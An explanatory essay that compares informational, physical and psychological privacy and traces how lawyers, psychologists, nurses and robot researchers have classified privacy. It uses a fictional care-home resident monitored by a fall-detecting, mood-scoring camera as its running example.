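# Informational, physical and psychological privacy, and why each matters for systems that sense people

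## What do informational, physical and psychological privacy mean?

Privacy is the condition of a person whom others cannot freely watch, touch, question or find out about. Philosophers and lawyers have argued over the word since the end of the nineteenth century, when photography and the tabloid press alarmed people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* entry concludes that the literature still has no definition everyone accepts. Many writers agree, though, that the word covers several things, and three matter a great deal once machines can sense people. Informational privacy concerns facts about a person, physical privacy concerns the body and the space around it, and psychological privacy concerns the mind.

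Take Mrs Pugh, who is 84 and lives in a care home. The home has put a sensing system on her bedroom wall. A sensing system is a device with software that detects people through light, sound, radio waves, heat, touch or bodily signals, and this one uses a camera. It alerts the staff when she falls, keeps a log of when she goes to bed, gets up or falls, and sends the staff a score for her mood, which it estimates from her face and movements.

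Mrs Pugh is fictional, but researchers have studied both the fall detection and the mood estimate. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes work on a robot whose camera detects falls in an older person's bathroom. For *Social aspects of privacy in technologically assisted dementia care*, Buhr (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 relatives about several devices, including a camera that would detect early signs of challenging behaviour by recognising emotions.

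Informational privacy is a person's control over information about herself, or other people's lack of it. An office worker loses some when a colleague picks her payslip off the printer and reads it. Mrs Pugh loses some when the night staff scroll through the log and learn that she left her bed five times. (The "or" in the definition hides a dispute between two accounts of privacy, the control account and the access account.)

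Physical privacy is freedom from unwanted access to one's body, personal space or territory, whether by entry, touch or direct observation. Somebody who opens an unlocked toilet door on a stranger slightly reduces the stranger's physical privacy, even if he learns nothing important. Patients have strong expectations of physical privacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy and Medicine* (2009), they expect that nobody will needlessly touch, crowd or gawk at them, or film them in secret.

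People can lose physical privacy through sight as well as touch, and perhaps through other senses too. *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics* (Rueben, Grimm and colleagues, 2017) cites the communication scholar Judee Burgoon for the idea that people gain physical privacy by blocking more channels, including sound and the smell of a neighbour's cooking. So if a carer watches the live picture while Mrs Pugh undresses, Mrs Pugh loses physical privacy although nobody has come into the room.

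Psychological privacy is freedom from unwanted exposure of, or interference with, one's thoughts, feelings and attention. Mental intrusion occurs when others disturb, pressure or occupy someone's mind, whether or not they learn anything. Mental exposure occurs when others come to know, or try to know, what someone thinks or feels. If your brother-in-law asks all through dinner why you are so quiet, until you tell him that your marriage is in trouble, his pestering is mental intrusion and his learning about your marriage is mental exposure.

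Mental exposure and mental intrusion can each happen without the other. If the unit on the wall sends a mood score to the nurses' station, that is mental exposure, though Mrs Pugh may never notice it. If a loudspeaker in the unit plays her cheerful music whenever the score drops, that is mental intrusion, even if no staff have looked at the score.

Definitions of psychological privacy do not always cover both exposure and intrusion. *Is it always watching?* (2025), a study of people's worries about social robots at home, defines it as control over information about one's own mental states, which covers only exposure. Yet the study also warns that such robots can produce psychological dependence and reduced self-reflection, effects that fit better under intrusion. Burgoon's broader definition, as summarised in *Privacy awareness among healthcare professionals in intensive care unit*, includes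 both the right to decide when to share one's thoughts and the right to control influences on one's thinking and feeling.

Mental exposure overlaps with informational privacy. "Low mood, Tuesday, 3 a.m." is a fact about Mrs Pugh, just as "fell, Tuesday, 3 a.m." is, and anyone who stole the log would have both. The entries differ only in subject, which may not be enough to put them under different kinds of privacy. Intrusion doesn't overlap in this way, because playing cheerful music reveals nothing about her. The definition of exposure also covers failed attempts to read a mind, so it includes software that gets the mood wrong.

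Two related terms are also common. Decisional privacy is freedom from interference in personal choices, such as whom to marry or, for Mrs Pugh, whether to have the unit on her wall. Social privacy is control over whom one interacts with, when and how much. An 81-year-old woman with dementia told Buhr that she liked both being alone and being in large groups, so long as she could decide for herself.

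Buhr classifies that remark under decisional privacy, so the boundary between the two is not firm. The boundary of psychological privacy is not firm either. Serenko (2014), in *Informational, Physical, and Psychological Privacy as Determinants of Patient Behaviour*, counts a patient's part in decisions about her own care as psychological privacy, though "decisional" seems to fit better.

### Loss, violation and right

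A loss of privacy is a reduction in someone's privacy, and it does not always wrong them. If a friend visits while you are crying and you let her see, she learns something about your state of mind and you lose some privacy, but she has done nothing wrong. A violation of privacy is a loss, or an attempt to cause one, that wrongs the person. A right to privacy is a person's moral or legal claim that others not reduce their privacy or try to, and it explains why some losses are wrongs and others are not.

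In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2016) uses the example of a couple talking at home to distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation of it. If they leave the windows open and a passer-by cannot help overhearing, their privacy is diminished, but the passer-by has done nothing wrong. If a spy uses a laser microphone to hear the same conversation through closed windows, the spy violates their privacy.

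Now suppose the couple suspect the spy and play music through loudspeakers pointed at the glass, so that he hears nothing. Macnish says the spy has wrongfully attempted to violate their informational privacy but has not violated it. The broader usage, which counts a wrongful attempt as a violation, suits sensing systems better, because a company can try to read people's feelings with software that cannot do it.

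Whether an observation violates someone's privacy can depend on its setting and purpose. When one of Buhr's interviewees, a 79-year-old man with early dementia, considered the emotion-recognition camera, he remarked that in prison you are under surveillance, while in a family people watch you so that they can help. He had seen only a description and an illustration of the device, so his remark isn't evidence of how living with it would feel, but his point about purpose still holds. If a carer responds to the alarm and finds Mrs Pugh half dressed on the floor, Mrs Pugh loses physical privacy, but the carer has not wronged her if she wanted the alarm for exactly this.

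Some would say the friend's visit involves no loss of privacy. The philosopher Julie Inness holds that someone who lets a trusted friend read a personal letter has brought the friend into her private realm and has lost no privacy. Macnish replies that she does lose some privacy but gains intimacy that is worth more. They disagree because they hold rival views of what privacy is.

### The access account and the control account

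On the access account, people lose privacy when others actually gain access to them, by seeing them, entering their room or reading their records. On the control account, they lose it when they can no longer decide who gains that access. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusion. But when somebody could switch on a camera to watch a person and never does, the person loses privacy only on the control account.

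Suppose the manager of the care home can start Mrs Pugh's camera from his office but never does so in two years. On the access account she has lost no privacy, because nobody has seen her. On the control account she lost privacy on the day the home gave him that control. *How We Can Make Sense of Control-Based Intuitions for Limited Access Conceptions* (Lundgren, 2021) describes a similar case, a prison cell with a hatch that someone else controls and never opens. As Lundgren summarizes the two accounts, others infringe your right to privacy on the control account if and only if they control access to your private matters, and on the access account if and only if they access them.

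Macnish defends the access account with an example in which someone leaves a diary in a coffee shop and returns half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. He considers four versions, varying whether the stranger has read the diary and whether she tries to blackmail the owner. The owner has lost control of the diary in all four, but Macnish's intuition is that the owner has lost no privacy in the two where the stranger hasn't read it. Macnish concludes that losing control is not enough for losing privacy. He thinks the argument also holds for physical space, so that if nobody gains access to your room, your privacy there is intact, whoever controls the room.

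None of this excuses the manager, because Macnish grants that losing control does harm, sometimes more than a loss of privacy would. The stranger who has not opened the diary can pretend she has read it, and her victim will be just as frightened. Whoever holds the diary can also gain by reading it, while its owner is harmed. And people who cannot tell whether anyone is watching tend to behave as if someone were, which was the idea behind Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison with a central watchtower. If Mrs Pugh undresses under the blankets because the camera might be on, Macnish can say that the manager has harmed her, but not that she has lost privacy.

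Inness would say that a dormant camera violates privacy even if nobody has looked through it. In one of her examples, a woman hides under her bed from a peeping Tom, and Inness thinks the core of the violation is that the woman has to hide in a place she is supposed to control. Macnish answers that the man did look into the bedroom, so the access account already condemns him, but this answer doesn't apply to the dormant camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem for the access account. A climber who falls into a crevasse is completely inaccessible, but nobody would say that she is enjoying her privacy.

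Lundgren tries to satisfy each side by widening the access view, so that others also infringe your right when they put your private matters at risk of access. A hacker who removes the protection from your files then infringes your right even if nobody ever opens them, and so, it seems, does whoever gave the manager control of a working camera. Since almost anything raises the risk slightly, Lundgren suggests counting only substantial increases.

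Dummy cameras are a problem even for this wider view. If the unit on the wall is an empty shell and Mrs Pugh does not know it, nobody controls access to her and there is no risk of access, yet she still changes how she behaves. Lundgren shows that one could widen the access view again, to cover making people believe they are at risk or leaving them unsure. He thinks this goes too far, because it confuses a right to privacy with a right to know that one's privacy is safe.

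The dispute between the access and control theories may be smaller than it seems, because some of it comes from confusing privacy with the right to privacy. Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, builds a version of the control theory to withstand the classic objections and argues that it collapses into the access theory. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt (2020), in *Too Much Info*, find some reason to prefer the control account of the *right* to privacy. One can accept both conclusions, though Lundgren would object that a right to privacy is a right to that same thing, so the two should have the same definition.

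The split is untidy, but it fits the dormant camera better than either account does alone. Nobody has seen Mrs Pugh, but the manager still should not be able to turn the camera on.

This matters beyond care homes. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet records in bulk, most of which no analyst would ever read. Critics called it a mass invasion of privacy, while the director of the US National Security Agency said that its programmes protected privacy. Macnish argues that the two sides were using different definitions of privacy.

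### The four steps of a sensing system

Sensing systems work in up to four steps: capture, storage, inference and action. Each step puts some kinds of privacy at risk more readily than others, and designers can often remove one step and keep the others.

Capture is the moment when a camera turns light from the room into an image. Other devices may capture sound, heat or a radio echo instead. This step most readily affects physical privacy, because the device is now observing a body in a bedroom, whether or not anyone keeps the picture. The philosopher Anita Allen describes privacy as inaccessibility to other people's surveillance devices as well as to their five senses. Her definition suggests that capture can reduce privacy before anyone looks at the image, though some would say no loss occurs until then.

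Storage affects informational privacy. A log lets people learn things about Mrs Pugh long afterwards, including people who have never been near her room. Not storing the data can help a good deal, as the bathroom robot illustrates. Zhong and Schmiedel report that when researchers presented the case, medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and about respecting a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought that observation was part of their duty. The researchers then designed software that analyses the movement of the joints instead of storing the camera's data. There would be no footage to leak, but the older person would still be undressing in front of a camera.

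Inference is the step in which software concludes something the camera did not directly record, such as that a shape on the floor is a person who has fallen, or that an expression means sadness. Conclusions about falls, illness or mood all affect informational privacy, and those about mood also affect psychological privacy because they expose a person's mental state. Emotion recognition software assigns emotional states to people based on their faces, voices, bodily signals or behaviour.

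These steps only roughly match the best-known breakdown of informational privacy, by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, which Rueben and colleagues adopt for robots. Solove's headings are invasion, collection, processing and dissemination. Collection is close to capture, and processing covers both storage and inference. Dissemination, such as passing the log to Mrs Pugh's daughter, is one of many things a system or its owner might do in the last step.

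Action is the hardest step to match with one kind of privacy, because the kind affected depends on what the system does. A loudspeaker that asks Mrs Pugh why she is sad intrudes on her psychological privacy. A message to her daughter affects her informational privacy by spreading information about her. A false alarm at three in the morning brings a carer into her room, which reduces her physical privacy and probably wakes her.

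## Who drew the distinction, and why do their lists differ?

Lawyers were the first to sort privacy into kinds, and psychologists, nurses and robot researchers later drew up their own lists. The groups were solving different problems, so their headings differ, and two lists may use the same heading for different things. The list with exactly three kinds became a questionnaire for Canadian patients, which explains some of its gaps.

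### Feelings in the law

In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, wanted a legal remedy against newspapers that printed gossip and photographers who no longer needed people to sit for a portrait. Existing law didn't offer one. Libel law covered damage to reputation, but gossip about a marriage can hurt a couple without making anyone think worse of them. The law also didn't compensate people for hurt feelings alone.

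Warren and Brandeis, in *The Right to Privacy*, therefore looked for a principle that judges were already using under another name. They found it in cases about unpublished letters, diaries and works of art. Courts would stop a stranger from publishing these, and usually explained that they were protecting the author's property.

Warren and Brandeis thought property could not be the real reason the law protects private writings. Suppose a man notes in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening. They said nobody who gets hold of the diary may publish this, even someone who obtained it honestly. Copyright doesn't explain the ban, because it protects the author's wording but leaves others free to report the fact, which is what the man wants to keep private. A court had gone just as far in *Prince Albert v. Strange*, when it forbade the publication even of a description of etchings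 that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure.

Warren and Brandeis argued that such people want peace of mind, and that the principle behind the cases is an "inviolate personality". Each person may ordinarily decide how far to share his "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" with others. In this theory, the mind is both what others may not expose and what is hurt when they do.

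They also argued that the protection should extend beyond written words to emotions, even when a person showed them only in conduct or "in facial expression". They anticipated the objection that a poem is deliberate while facial expressions are often involuntary, and replied that courts already protected casual letters, which take little deliberation. But a person still chooses to write a casual letter, whereas nobody chooses to blush. The right they argued for was also chiefly a right against publication, so it would not have covered a neighbour who noticed the blush and told nobody.

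By 1960 American courts had decided many privacy cases, and William Prosser, a leading scholar of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), sorted them into four wrongs: intruding on someone's solitude or private affairs, publicising embarrassing private facts about them, presenting them to the public in a false light, and using their name or likeness for one's own advantage.

Prosser sorted the cases by what the defendant had done, so hurt feelings got no category of their own, although they were often the reason for suing. By contrast, Wade suggested in *Defamation and the Right of Privacy* that the whole law of privacy might someday become part of a broader tort of intentionally inflicting mental suffering. Richards and Solove (2010) credit Prosser with making the privacy torts orderly and respectable, but think his four narrow categories left the law badly prepared for the problems of the information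 age.

A list of wrongs is hard to turn into a list of kinds of privacy. Rueben and colleagues present Prosser's four torts as a division of informational privacy, yet they count trespassing under the first tort. By that classification, a trespasser who wanders round your garden and learns nothing has invaded your informational privacy, which seems wrong.

Decisional privacy came from constitutional law. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the US Supreme Court overturned the convictions of a doctor and the director of a birth control organisation who had advised married people on contraception, and explicitly recognised a constitutional right to privacy. *Roe v. Wade* extended this right to abortion in 1973, and the court overruled *Roe* in 2022. In these cases, "privacy" meant the freedom to make a decision, regardless of who knew about it. Koops, Newell and colleagues (2017), in *A Typology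 of Privacy*, point out that European lawyers don't use the term "decisional privacy", although European human rights law also protects the decision whether to become a parent as part of private life.

### Withdrawing from other people, and letting them in

Alan Westin, an American lawyer and political scientist, published *Privacy and Freedom* in 1967, when public worry about computer records was growing. He defined privacy as the claim of people, groups and institutions to determine when, how and to what extent others learn information about them. This definition covers informational privacy and is an early version of the control account.

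Westin also described privacy as a person's voluntary and temporary withdrawal from society, by physical or psychological means. At a family party, you can withdraw physically by going upstairs, or psychologically by staying on the sofa and keeping your thoughts to yourself. Later writers used the same two words to name two kinds of privacy.

He distinguished four states that a person may withdraw into:

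- solitude, in which a person is apart from everyone else
- intimacy, in which a small group such as a couple, a family or a few colleagues is apart from everyone else
- anonymity, in which a person is out in public, or publishes something, without others identifying him
- reserve, in which a person holds part of himself back, and the people around him respect this

Reserve is closest to psychological privacy. Koops and colleagues summarise it as a psychological barrier against unwanted intrusion that depends on other people's discretion. For example, if a colleague asks how you are after your father's funeral, you say "fine", and he changes the subject, he has helped you keep your grief to yourself.

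According to Koops and colleagues, Westin thought that a person could be in solitude without peace of mind, even while believing that God or some secret authority was watching. So Mrs Pugh would be in solitude if she were alone in her bedroom with an empty camera casing on the wall, however much the casing bothered her.

In 1975 the social psychologist Irwin Altman used privacy for a different purpose, to connect research on personal space, territory and crowding, which were being studied separately. He defined it as selective control of access to oneself or one's group. People want more contact at some times and less at others, and they adjust it with words, posture, distance, doors and customs. In his account, people who get more contact than they want feel crowded or invaded, and people who get less feel isolated.

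Altman counted both too little privacy and too much as failures to reach the right level. If Mrs Pugh sits alone all Sunday hoping for a visitor, most people would say she has plenty of privacy and not enough company. Altman would say she has more privacy than she wants. This is an unusual use of the word, but without it a theory of privacy has trouble explaining why someone can welcome a closed door in the morning and be miserable behind it by noon.

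Altman also held that access runs in two directions. Some things go out from a person to others, such as what she tells them, and some come in, such as a neighbour's noise. This resembles the difference between mental exposure and mental intrusion, and may be why writers group the two under one heading. Altman had no separate heading for the mind, because "the self" in his definition is the whole person.

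### Four headings for talkers and nurses

Burgoon's *Privacy and Communication*, first published in 1982, brought the subject to communication researchers. She noted that consumer advocates feared computerised information banks, designers feared the effects of crowded cities, and prison experts were struggling with overcrowding. She thought privacy was an urgent practical concern and could also be useful in theory, because it might explain many of people's motives for communicating.

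Her list has four dimensions: physical, social, psychological and informational. The physical dimension includes territory as well as the blocking of sights, sounds and smells. In her view, people have more physical privacy when they have more territory, better territory (with well-insulated walls, for instance) or less disputed control over it.

Leino-Kilpi, Välimäki and colleagues (2001) used the same four headings for nursing in *Privacy: A review of the literature*. They wanted to address the problem that nurses treated privacy as an important concept but had not clarified it. They found that researchers had studied privacy mostly in hospitals and mostly in its physical dimension, so there was much less evidence on the psychological dimension.

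Burgoon and the nursing review use the same names for types of privacy but define them differently. Burgoon put influence on a person's thinking under psychological privacy. As Rueben and colleagues report the nursing review, psychological privacy concerns "thoughts and values", while social privacy concerns interactions with other people "and influence from them". So if a nurse keeps nagging a patient to pray, that falls under psychological privacy in Burgoon's list but seems to fit better under social privacy in the nursing review's.

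### How four became three

For her master's thesis in social work, *Measuring Patients' Perceptions of Privacy and Its Outcomes in Health Care*, Serenko (2011) wanted a questionnaire to measure how private people feel during appointments with their family doctor. She took her three dimensions, informational, physical and psychological, from Burgoon and from a 1989 study by Parrott and colleagues, but left out Burgoon's social dimension. She said she chose the three because they were practical and relevant for patients.

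Serenko divided each dimension in two. Informational privacy covers how the doctor acquires information and what he then does with it. Physical privacy covers the patient's personal space and "interactional space", meaning the doctor's office, including its furniture and how well its walls keep voices in. She left out public places and the patient's home because Canadian doctors rarely see patients there. That was sensible for her purpose, but Mrs Pugh's camera is in a bedroom.

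Psychological privacy consists of individual values and decisional autonomy. Patients say whether they agree with statements such as "My doctor does not impose his/her personal and cultural values on me" and "I am in control of my health decisions." (Among the 100 Canadians who filled in the questionnaire, this dimension had no effect on their overall sense of privacy.)

The psychological statements are about respect, pressure and consent, not whether the doctor can find out what the patient is feeling. If a surgery secretly filmed its patients and scored their moods, a patient who didn't know could still agree with every statement. So the questionnaire covers a good deal about mental intrusion and decisional privacy, but very little about mental exposure.

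### A list for robots

Rueben and colleagues wanted to run experiments on people and robots, and they thought they could not test a hypothesis about "privacy" without choosing a small part of it. They therefore divided the four headings from the nursing review until they reached things an experimenter could measure. One suggested question is whether you would feel comfortable changing your shirt while alone in a room with a robot staring at you.

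That question is meant to measure modesty, which comes under physical privacy along with personal space and territoriality. Territoriality covers intrusion, obtrusion and contamination, which mean roughly entering someone's territory, pressing one's own claims into it, and soiling it. Rueben and colleagues took modesty from Anita Allen's work on medicine, where it helps to explain why some patients ask for a doctor of their own sex.

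The psychological heading has only two items, interrogation and psychological distance. Interrogation goes back to Westin's account of American law, in which courts began to protect people from unfair questioning about their politics. Psychological distance comes from research on how people space themselves when they meet. A robot that keeps asking Mrs Pugh why she is sad would be interrogating her, and one that behaves like an old friend on the first day might be too close psychologically, even from across the room.

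Neither item clearly covers a robot that silently works out her mood from her face. An experimenter could file that under informational privacy, as collection or processing, or under "public gaze", which Rueben and colleagues placed under social privacy. The social heading is the longest apart from Solove's headings for information, and it includes all four of Westin's states, even though one of them, reserve, is a way of keeping one's thoughts from others.

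### Lists without a psychological heading

Philosophers and lawyers have produced lists that do not mention psychology. Roessler (2018), in *Three Dimensions of Privacy*, names decisional, informational and local privacy. She asks what privacy does for a person's freedom, so she sorts it by the freedoms it protects.

For Roessler, decisional privacy begins with sex and reproduction and extends to how people live in general. If a woman wears religious dress at work, her colleagues should treat it as none of their business, even though they can see it. Informational privacy lets people manage what others know about them, and so present themselves differently to a boss, a friend and a lover. Local privacy is the privacy of the home, where people can be alone or deal with their families away from public roles.

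Thoughts and feelings fall under all three of Roessler's headings. She puts the privacy to think and write under local privacy, citing Virginia Woolf and George Orwell, for whom it depended on having a room. A person's sense of who she is belongs mainly to decisional privacy, and what others learn about her feelings presumably belongs to informational privacy. Roessler also divides the body, treating decisions about it as decisional privacy and shielding it from other people's eyes as local privacy.

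One could say that Roessler doesn't need a separate category for psychological privacy, because all her categories protect the mind. That argument works better for the writer in her room than for a person in a waiting room while a camera analyzes her face, since that person has no private space there to lose and may have no decision to make. Roessler can still object that the person has lost control of what others know about her, but this treats mental exposure as simply a loss of informational privacy.

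Koops and colleagues built their list from law. They complained that earlier lists were often haphazard and drew on a single legal culture, usually the American one, and that writers since the 1960s had concentrated too much on information. They assumed that the most important kinds of privacy would have found their way into constitutions, and compared those of the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovenia. (The United Kingdom has no written constitution, so they relied on other law there.)

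First they grouped the privacy provisions, treating items close together in a text as probably related. Then they checked the groups against about 27 other constitutions in English translation and found no major differences. Finally they read privacy scholars from the nine countries to find the dimensions those scholars use to distinguish types of privacy.

The result is a grid of eight types. One axis runs from the most personal zone of life to the most public. The other runs from being let alone to developing oneself, so that each zone contains one type of each sort:

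- in the personal zone, bodily privacy (nobody touches or restrains you) and intellectual privacy (of thought, opinion and belief)
- in the intimate zone, spatial privacy (chiefly of the home) and decisional privacy
- in the semi-private zone, communicational privacy (of letters and conversations) and associational privacy (choosing whom to mix with)
- in the public zone, proprietary privacy (using property to hide things, as with a handbag) and behavioural privacy (staying inconspicuous while others can see you)

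Informational privacy is a ninth type that overlaps with all the others.

Koops and colleagues' category of intellectual privacy is psychological privacy under another name. They had to assemble it from several rights because constitutions seldom protect the mind under the word "privacy". Constitutions instead protect freedom of thought, religion and expression, and defendants' right not to testify against themselves. Italian lawyers reason that freedom to express a thought includes freedom to keep it to oneself. Slovenia protects physical and mental integrity in one provision. When the Dutch added a right to the inviolability of the body to their constitution, lawmakers decided that it covered an intrusion on the mind only if somebody also touched the body. Other intrusions on the mind would fall under the general right to privacy.

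Feelings have a less certain place. Koops and colleagues define intellectual privacy by thought, opinions and beliefs, and a low mood is none of these. Finn, Wright and Friedewald had earlier listed "privacy of thoughts and feelings" as a type, partly because they expected devices that connect brains to computers to make both accessible. Koops and colleagues say that their own model includes every type on that list, but they do not make clear where feelings fit.

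Their reliance on constitutions may be the reason. A constitution reflects its drafters' worries, and few drafters can have worried that a machine would read a citizen's mood. Koops and colleagues themselves warn that the things the law protects are stand-ins for kinds of privacy, and that new technology can make them less accurate.

### The lists side by side

| Author | Purpose | Kinds named | Where the mind goes |
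|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and Brandeis (1890) | Find a remedy against the press and photographers | One right, covering private facts, thoughts and emotions | Others may not publish thoughts and feelings; distress is the harm |
| Prosser (1960) | Put American court cases in order | Intrusion, disclosure of private facts, false light, appropriation | No heading |
| Westin (1967) | Explain privacy and defend it against new surveillance | Solitude, intimacy, anonymity, reserve | Mainly reserve |
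| Altman (1975) | Connect personal space, territory and crowding | One process of opening and closing | Part of "the self" |
| Burgoon (1982) | Explain how people communicate | Physical, social, psychological, informational | Psychological, including influence from others |
| Leino-Kilpi and colleagues (2001) | Clarify the concept for nursing | Physical, psychological, social, informational | Thoughts and values under psychological; influence from others under social |
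| Serenko (2011) | Measure how private patients feel with their doctor | Informational, physical, psychological | Psychological, together with decisions |
| Rueben and colleagues (2017) | Make privacy measurable in robot experiments | Informational, physical, psychological, social | Interrogation and distance under psychological; reserve under social |
| Koops and colleagues (2017) | Compare privacy across countries | Bodily, spatial, communicational, proprietary, intellectual, decisional, associational, behavioural; informational overlaps all | Thoughts and beliefs under intellectual; feelings unclear |
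| Roessler (2018) | Show which freedoms privacy protects | Decisional, informational, local | Spread over all three |

### What the three-part list leaves out

Social privacy probably dropped out because of the setting. A patient sitting in front of her doctor has already chosen whom to see, and the two are alone. The remaining questions are what the doctor learns, how he handles her body and whether he respects her mind.

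There is also a general argument for leaving out social privacy, which is that it may just be the other kinds combined. If nobody can enter your room, watch you, question you or read your letters, you already have most of what Westin meant by solitude. Listing social privacy separately could then count the same loss twice.

The argument fails for isolation. Suppose the care home decides that, with cameras in the bedrooms, the night staff no longer need to look in on residents. Fewer people see Mrs Pugh in her nightdress, and nobody wakes her, so she may gain physical and psychological privacy. But if she liked having a chat at midnight, she now has less company than she wants and no way to get more. This is a failure of privacy under Altman's theory, but the three-part list doesn't cover it.

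The three-part list also misses some losses that people suffer because of how others are affected. If Mrs Pugh's friend Mr Lacey stops his Thursday visits because he doesn't want to be on camera, the list can describe what he was avoiding, since the camera would have reduced his own privacy. But it has no term for Mrs Pugh's loss of a say in whom she spends Thursdays with. Koops and colleagues would call this a loss of associational privacy, and Rueben and colleagues would put it under "association".

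Decisional privacy is easier to leave out because its status as privacy is doubtful. A law that forbids two people to marry takes away a choice without anyone having to learn anything about them, touch them or read their minds. Many people would call this a loss of liberty rather than privacy. Roessler would include decisional privacy, since she thinks all privacy protects a person's freedom to lead her own life, and that choosing how to live is central to that freedom.

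Serenko kept decisions in the list by moving them under psychological privacy. This also has a drawback, because the heading then covers two different complaints. A patient whose doctor ignores her refusal of a drug needs the doctor to listen, but one whose doctor has software that reads her feelings may need the software switched off, and very attentive listening could make things worse.

With sensing systems, a person's choice matters both when someone decides to install the device and when staff act on what it reports. If the home puts up Mrs Pugh's unit after she has said no, it has overridden her choice, even if it takes the unit down the next day before anyone has switched it on. If her mood score is low on Friday and staff cancel her trip to the seaside without asking her, she loses that choice as well as the privacy of her mood. She might not have minded them knowing that she was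 sad, and she might still have wanted to go.

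## Are these three kinds of privacy, or one?

These lists have different headings, but they all divide privacy into parts. Some philosophers doubt that division. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that the right to privacy has no content of its own, in which case all three kinds would consist of other rights. W. A. Parent argued in 1983 that privacy concerns only knowledge. On Parent's view, entering someone's bedroom at night may be wrong, but it is not a loss of privacy.

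### Thomson's green elbows

Thomson took cases that most people would call violations of privacy and asked whether a more familiar right already explained each wrong. *Privacy, Private Property and Collective Property* (Lever, 2011) reviews several of them. In one, somebody creeps into your house and paints your elbows green. He has entered your house and touched your body, over which you have rights much like an owner's. Thomson thinks these rights fully explain the wrong, without appeal to a right to privacy.

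Suppose you keep a pornographic picture in a safe and somebody looks at it with an X-ray machine. He violates your right, as the picture's owner, to keep it out of sight. If he instead listens at your closed window while you quarrel with your husband, he violates your right not to be listened to, which Thomson counts among your rights over your own person.

You can waive, or give up, these rights by what you do. If you quarrel with the window wide open, a passer-by may stop and listen, and if you leave the picture lying about, anyone may look at it. Thomson even thinks that owning a watch gives you a right that others not look at it, which you waive by wearing it in the street. She says the same about your face and body, so a man who looks at you with an X-ray machine from outside your house violates a right you have not waived.

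Thomson called her proposal a simplifying hypothesis. A Pomona College lecturer explains that, on this view, you have privacy rights because you have rights over your property and your person, never the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a cluster of rights, in which a few "grand" rights, such as property, account for many "ungrand" ones, such as the right against eavesdropping.

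Rights over property and the person limit how others may find things out, ruling out torture and threats as well as X-ray machines, but they do much less to limit what people do with facts they already have. Thomson thinks any right against publication would have to come from a right not to suffer distress, and that freedom of the press outweighs that right. She recognises no right against gossip, however much it hurts. Her account therefore gives people almost no protection against the wrong Warren and Brandeis cared about most.

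Thomson's account also has trouble with psychological privacy. Suppose a colleague sees from your face in the canteen that you have fallen in love. He has only looked at you, in a place where you have waived your right not to be looked at. This is mental exposure, but Thomson can't point to a right that he violated. She might say that he did nothing wrong, which is plausible in a canteen.

Lever argues that Thomson's rules about waiving rights are less clear than they seem. If an open French window waives your right not to be overheard, Lever asks why it doesn't also waive your right to keep strangers out, so that a passer-by could walk in and read your books. Lever answers that keeping people out of your home matters much more than not being overheard, and that people must be able to air their rooms. But then we can't tell what an open window waives without first asking what each right is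 for.

She makes a similar point about being in public. Stanley Benn, another philosopher, distinguished a passer-by's glance from a fixed stare, which may violate your privacy even in the street. A film star who goes out for a pint of milk has not obviously agreed to be photographed.

Lever's best example is the writer J. D. Salinger. When his former partner Joyce Maynard wrote a memoir of their life together, he lost privacy but had no property to defend, because nobody owns a shared past. Although he could not stop her from selling the letters he had written her, he had persuaded a court that nobody could publish their contents without his permission. Here he did use a property right, but he wanted silence rather than a share of the profits, and Lever thinks that calling his interest "ownership" hides this.

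Even if the right to privacy could be reduced to other rights, that would not reduce the concept of privacy. O'Hara (2018), in *Privacy: Essentially Contested, a Family Resemblance Concept, or a Family of Conceptions?*, points out that American law contains no right to champagne, yet champagne exists. Two things can also differ even if a right to one is the same as a right to the other. O'Hara reads Thomson as writing about law, whereas the Pomona lecturer thinks she mostly means moral rights, but the point holds either way. Thomson could be correct about rights and there could still be three different ways of losing privacy.

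### Scanlon's zones and DeCew's cluster

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon replied to Thomson in the same year. He agreed that there is no single, overarching right to privacy, but thought that the rights in the cluster share a basis in people's interest in being free from certain kinds of intrusion. Societies protect this interest by marking out zones. Some zones are places, such as the home, and others are situations in which certain questions are out of order. One of Scanlon's examples is a dinner guest asking the others what they earn.

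The zones are set by convention, so they differ between societies. Once a society has set them, people inside them can stop being "continually alert for possible observers", as Scanlon puts it. He therefore doesn't need Thomson's odd right not to be looked at. On his account, others may look at you when you are outside your zones, but they may not look into them.

Scanlon also thinks that zones need not match what you own. Thomson says that the man with the X-ray machine wrongs you because you own the picture. Scanlon replies that the man would still violate your privacy if a friend had lent you the picture and you had put it in a hotel safe, so that you owned neither. He also thinks that somebody who looks through your bathroom window hoping to see you step out of the shower violates your right to privacy, even if you aren't there and he learns nothing about you.

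The bathroom case separates physical privacy from information, but Scanlon's account has trouble with people who have no unobserved zone. The lecturer at Pomona College notes that Warren and Brandeis lived in a world of servants, with someone always around. They could hardly expect to go unobserved at home, but they wanted the law to stop people from spreading what they saw. An interest in not having to watch out for observers is different from an interest in controlling what observers repeat, so Scanlon's common foundation may be two foundations.

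Judith DeCew accepts this sort of variety. Her 1997 book *In Pursuit of Privacy* treats privacy as a cluster of interests that belong together, unlike Thomson's cluster of rights that belong elsewhere. DeCew groups these interests as informational privacy, accessibility privacy (who can observe or reach a person) and expressive privacy (the freedom to express oneself and choose how to live). *The right to privacy unveiled* classifies her account as a hybrid because it combines rights of control with rights to restrict access.

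The first two groups in DeCew's cluster resemble informational and physical privacy. The third is closer to decisional than to psychological privacy, so the cluster doesn't prove that psychological privacy is a separate kind. It does show that someone can reject Thomson's reduction without believing that privacy is one simple thing.

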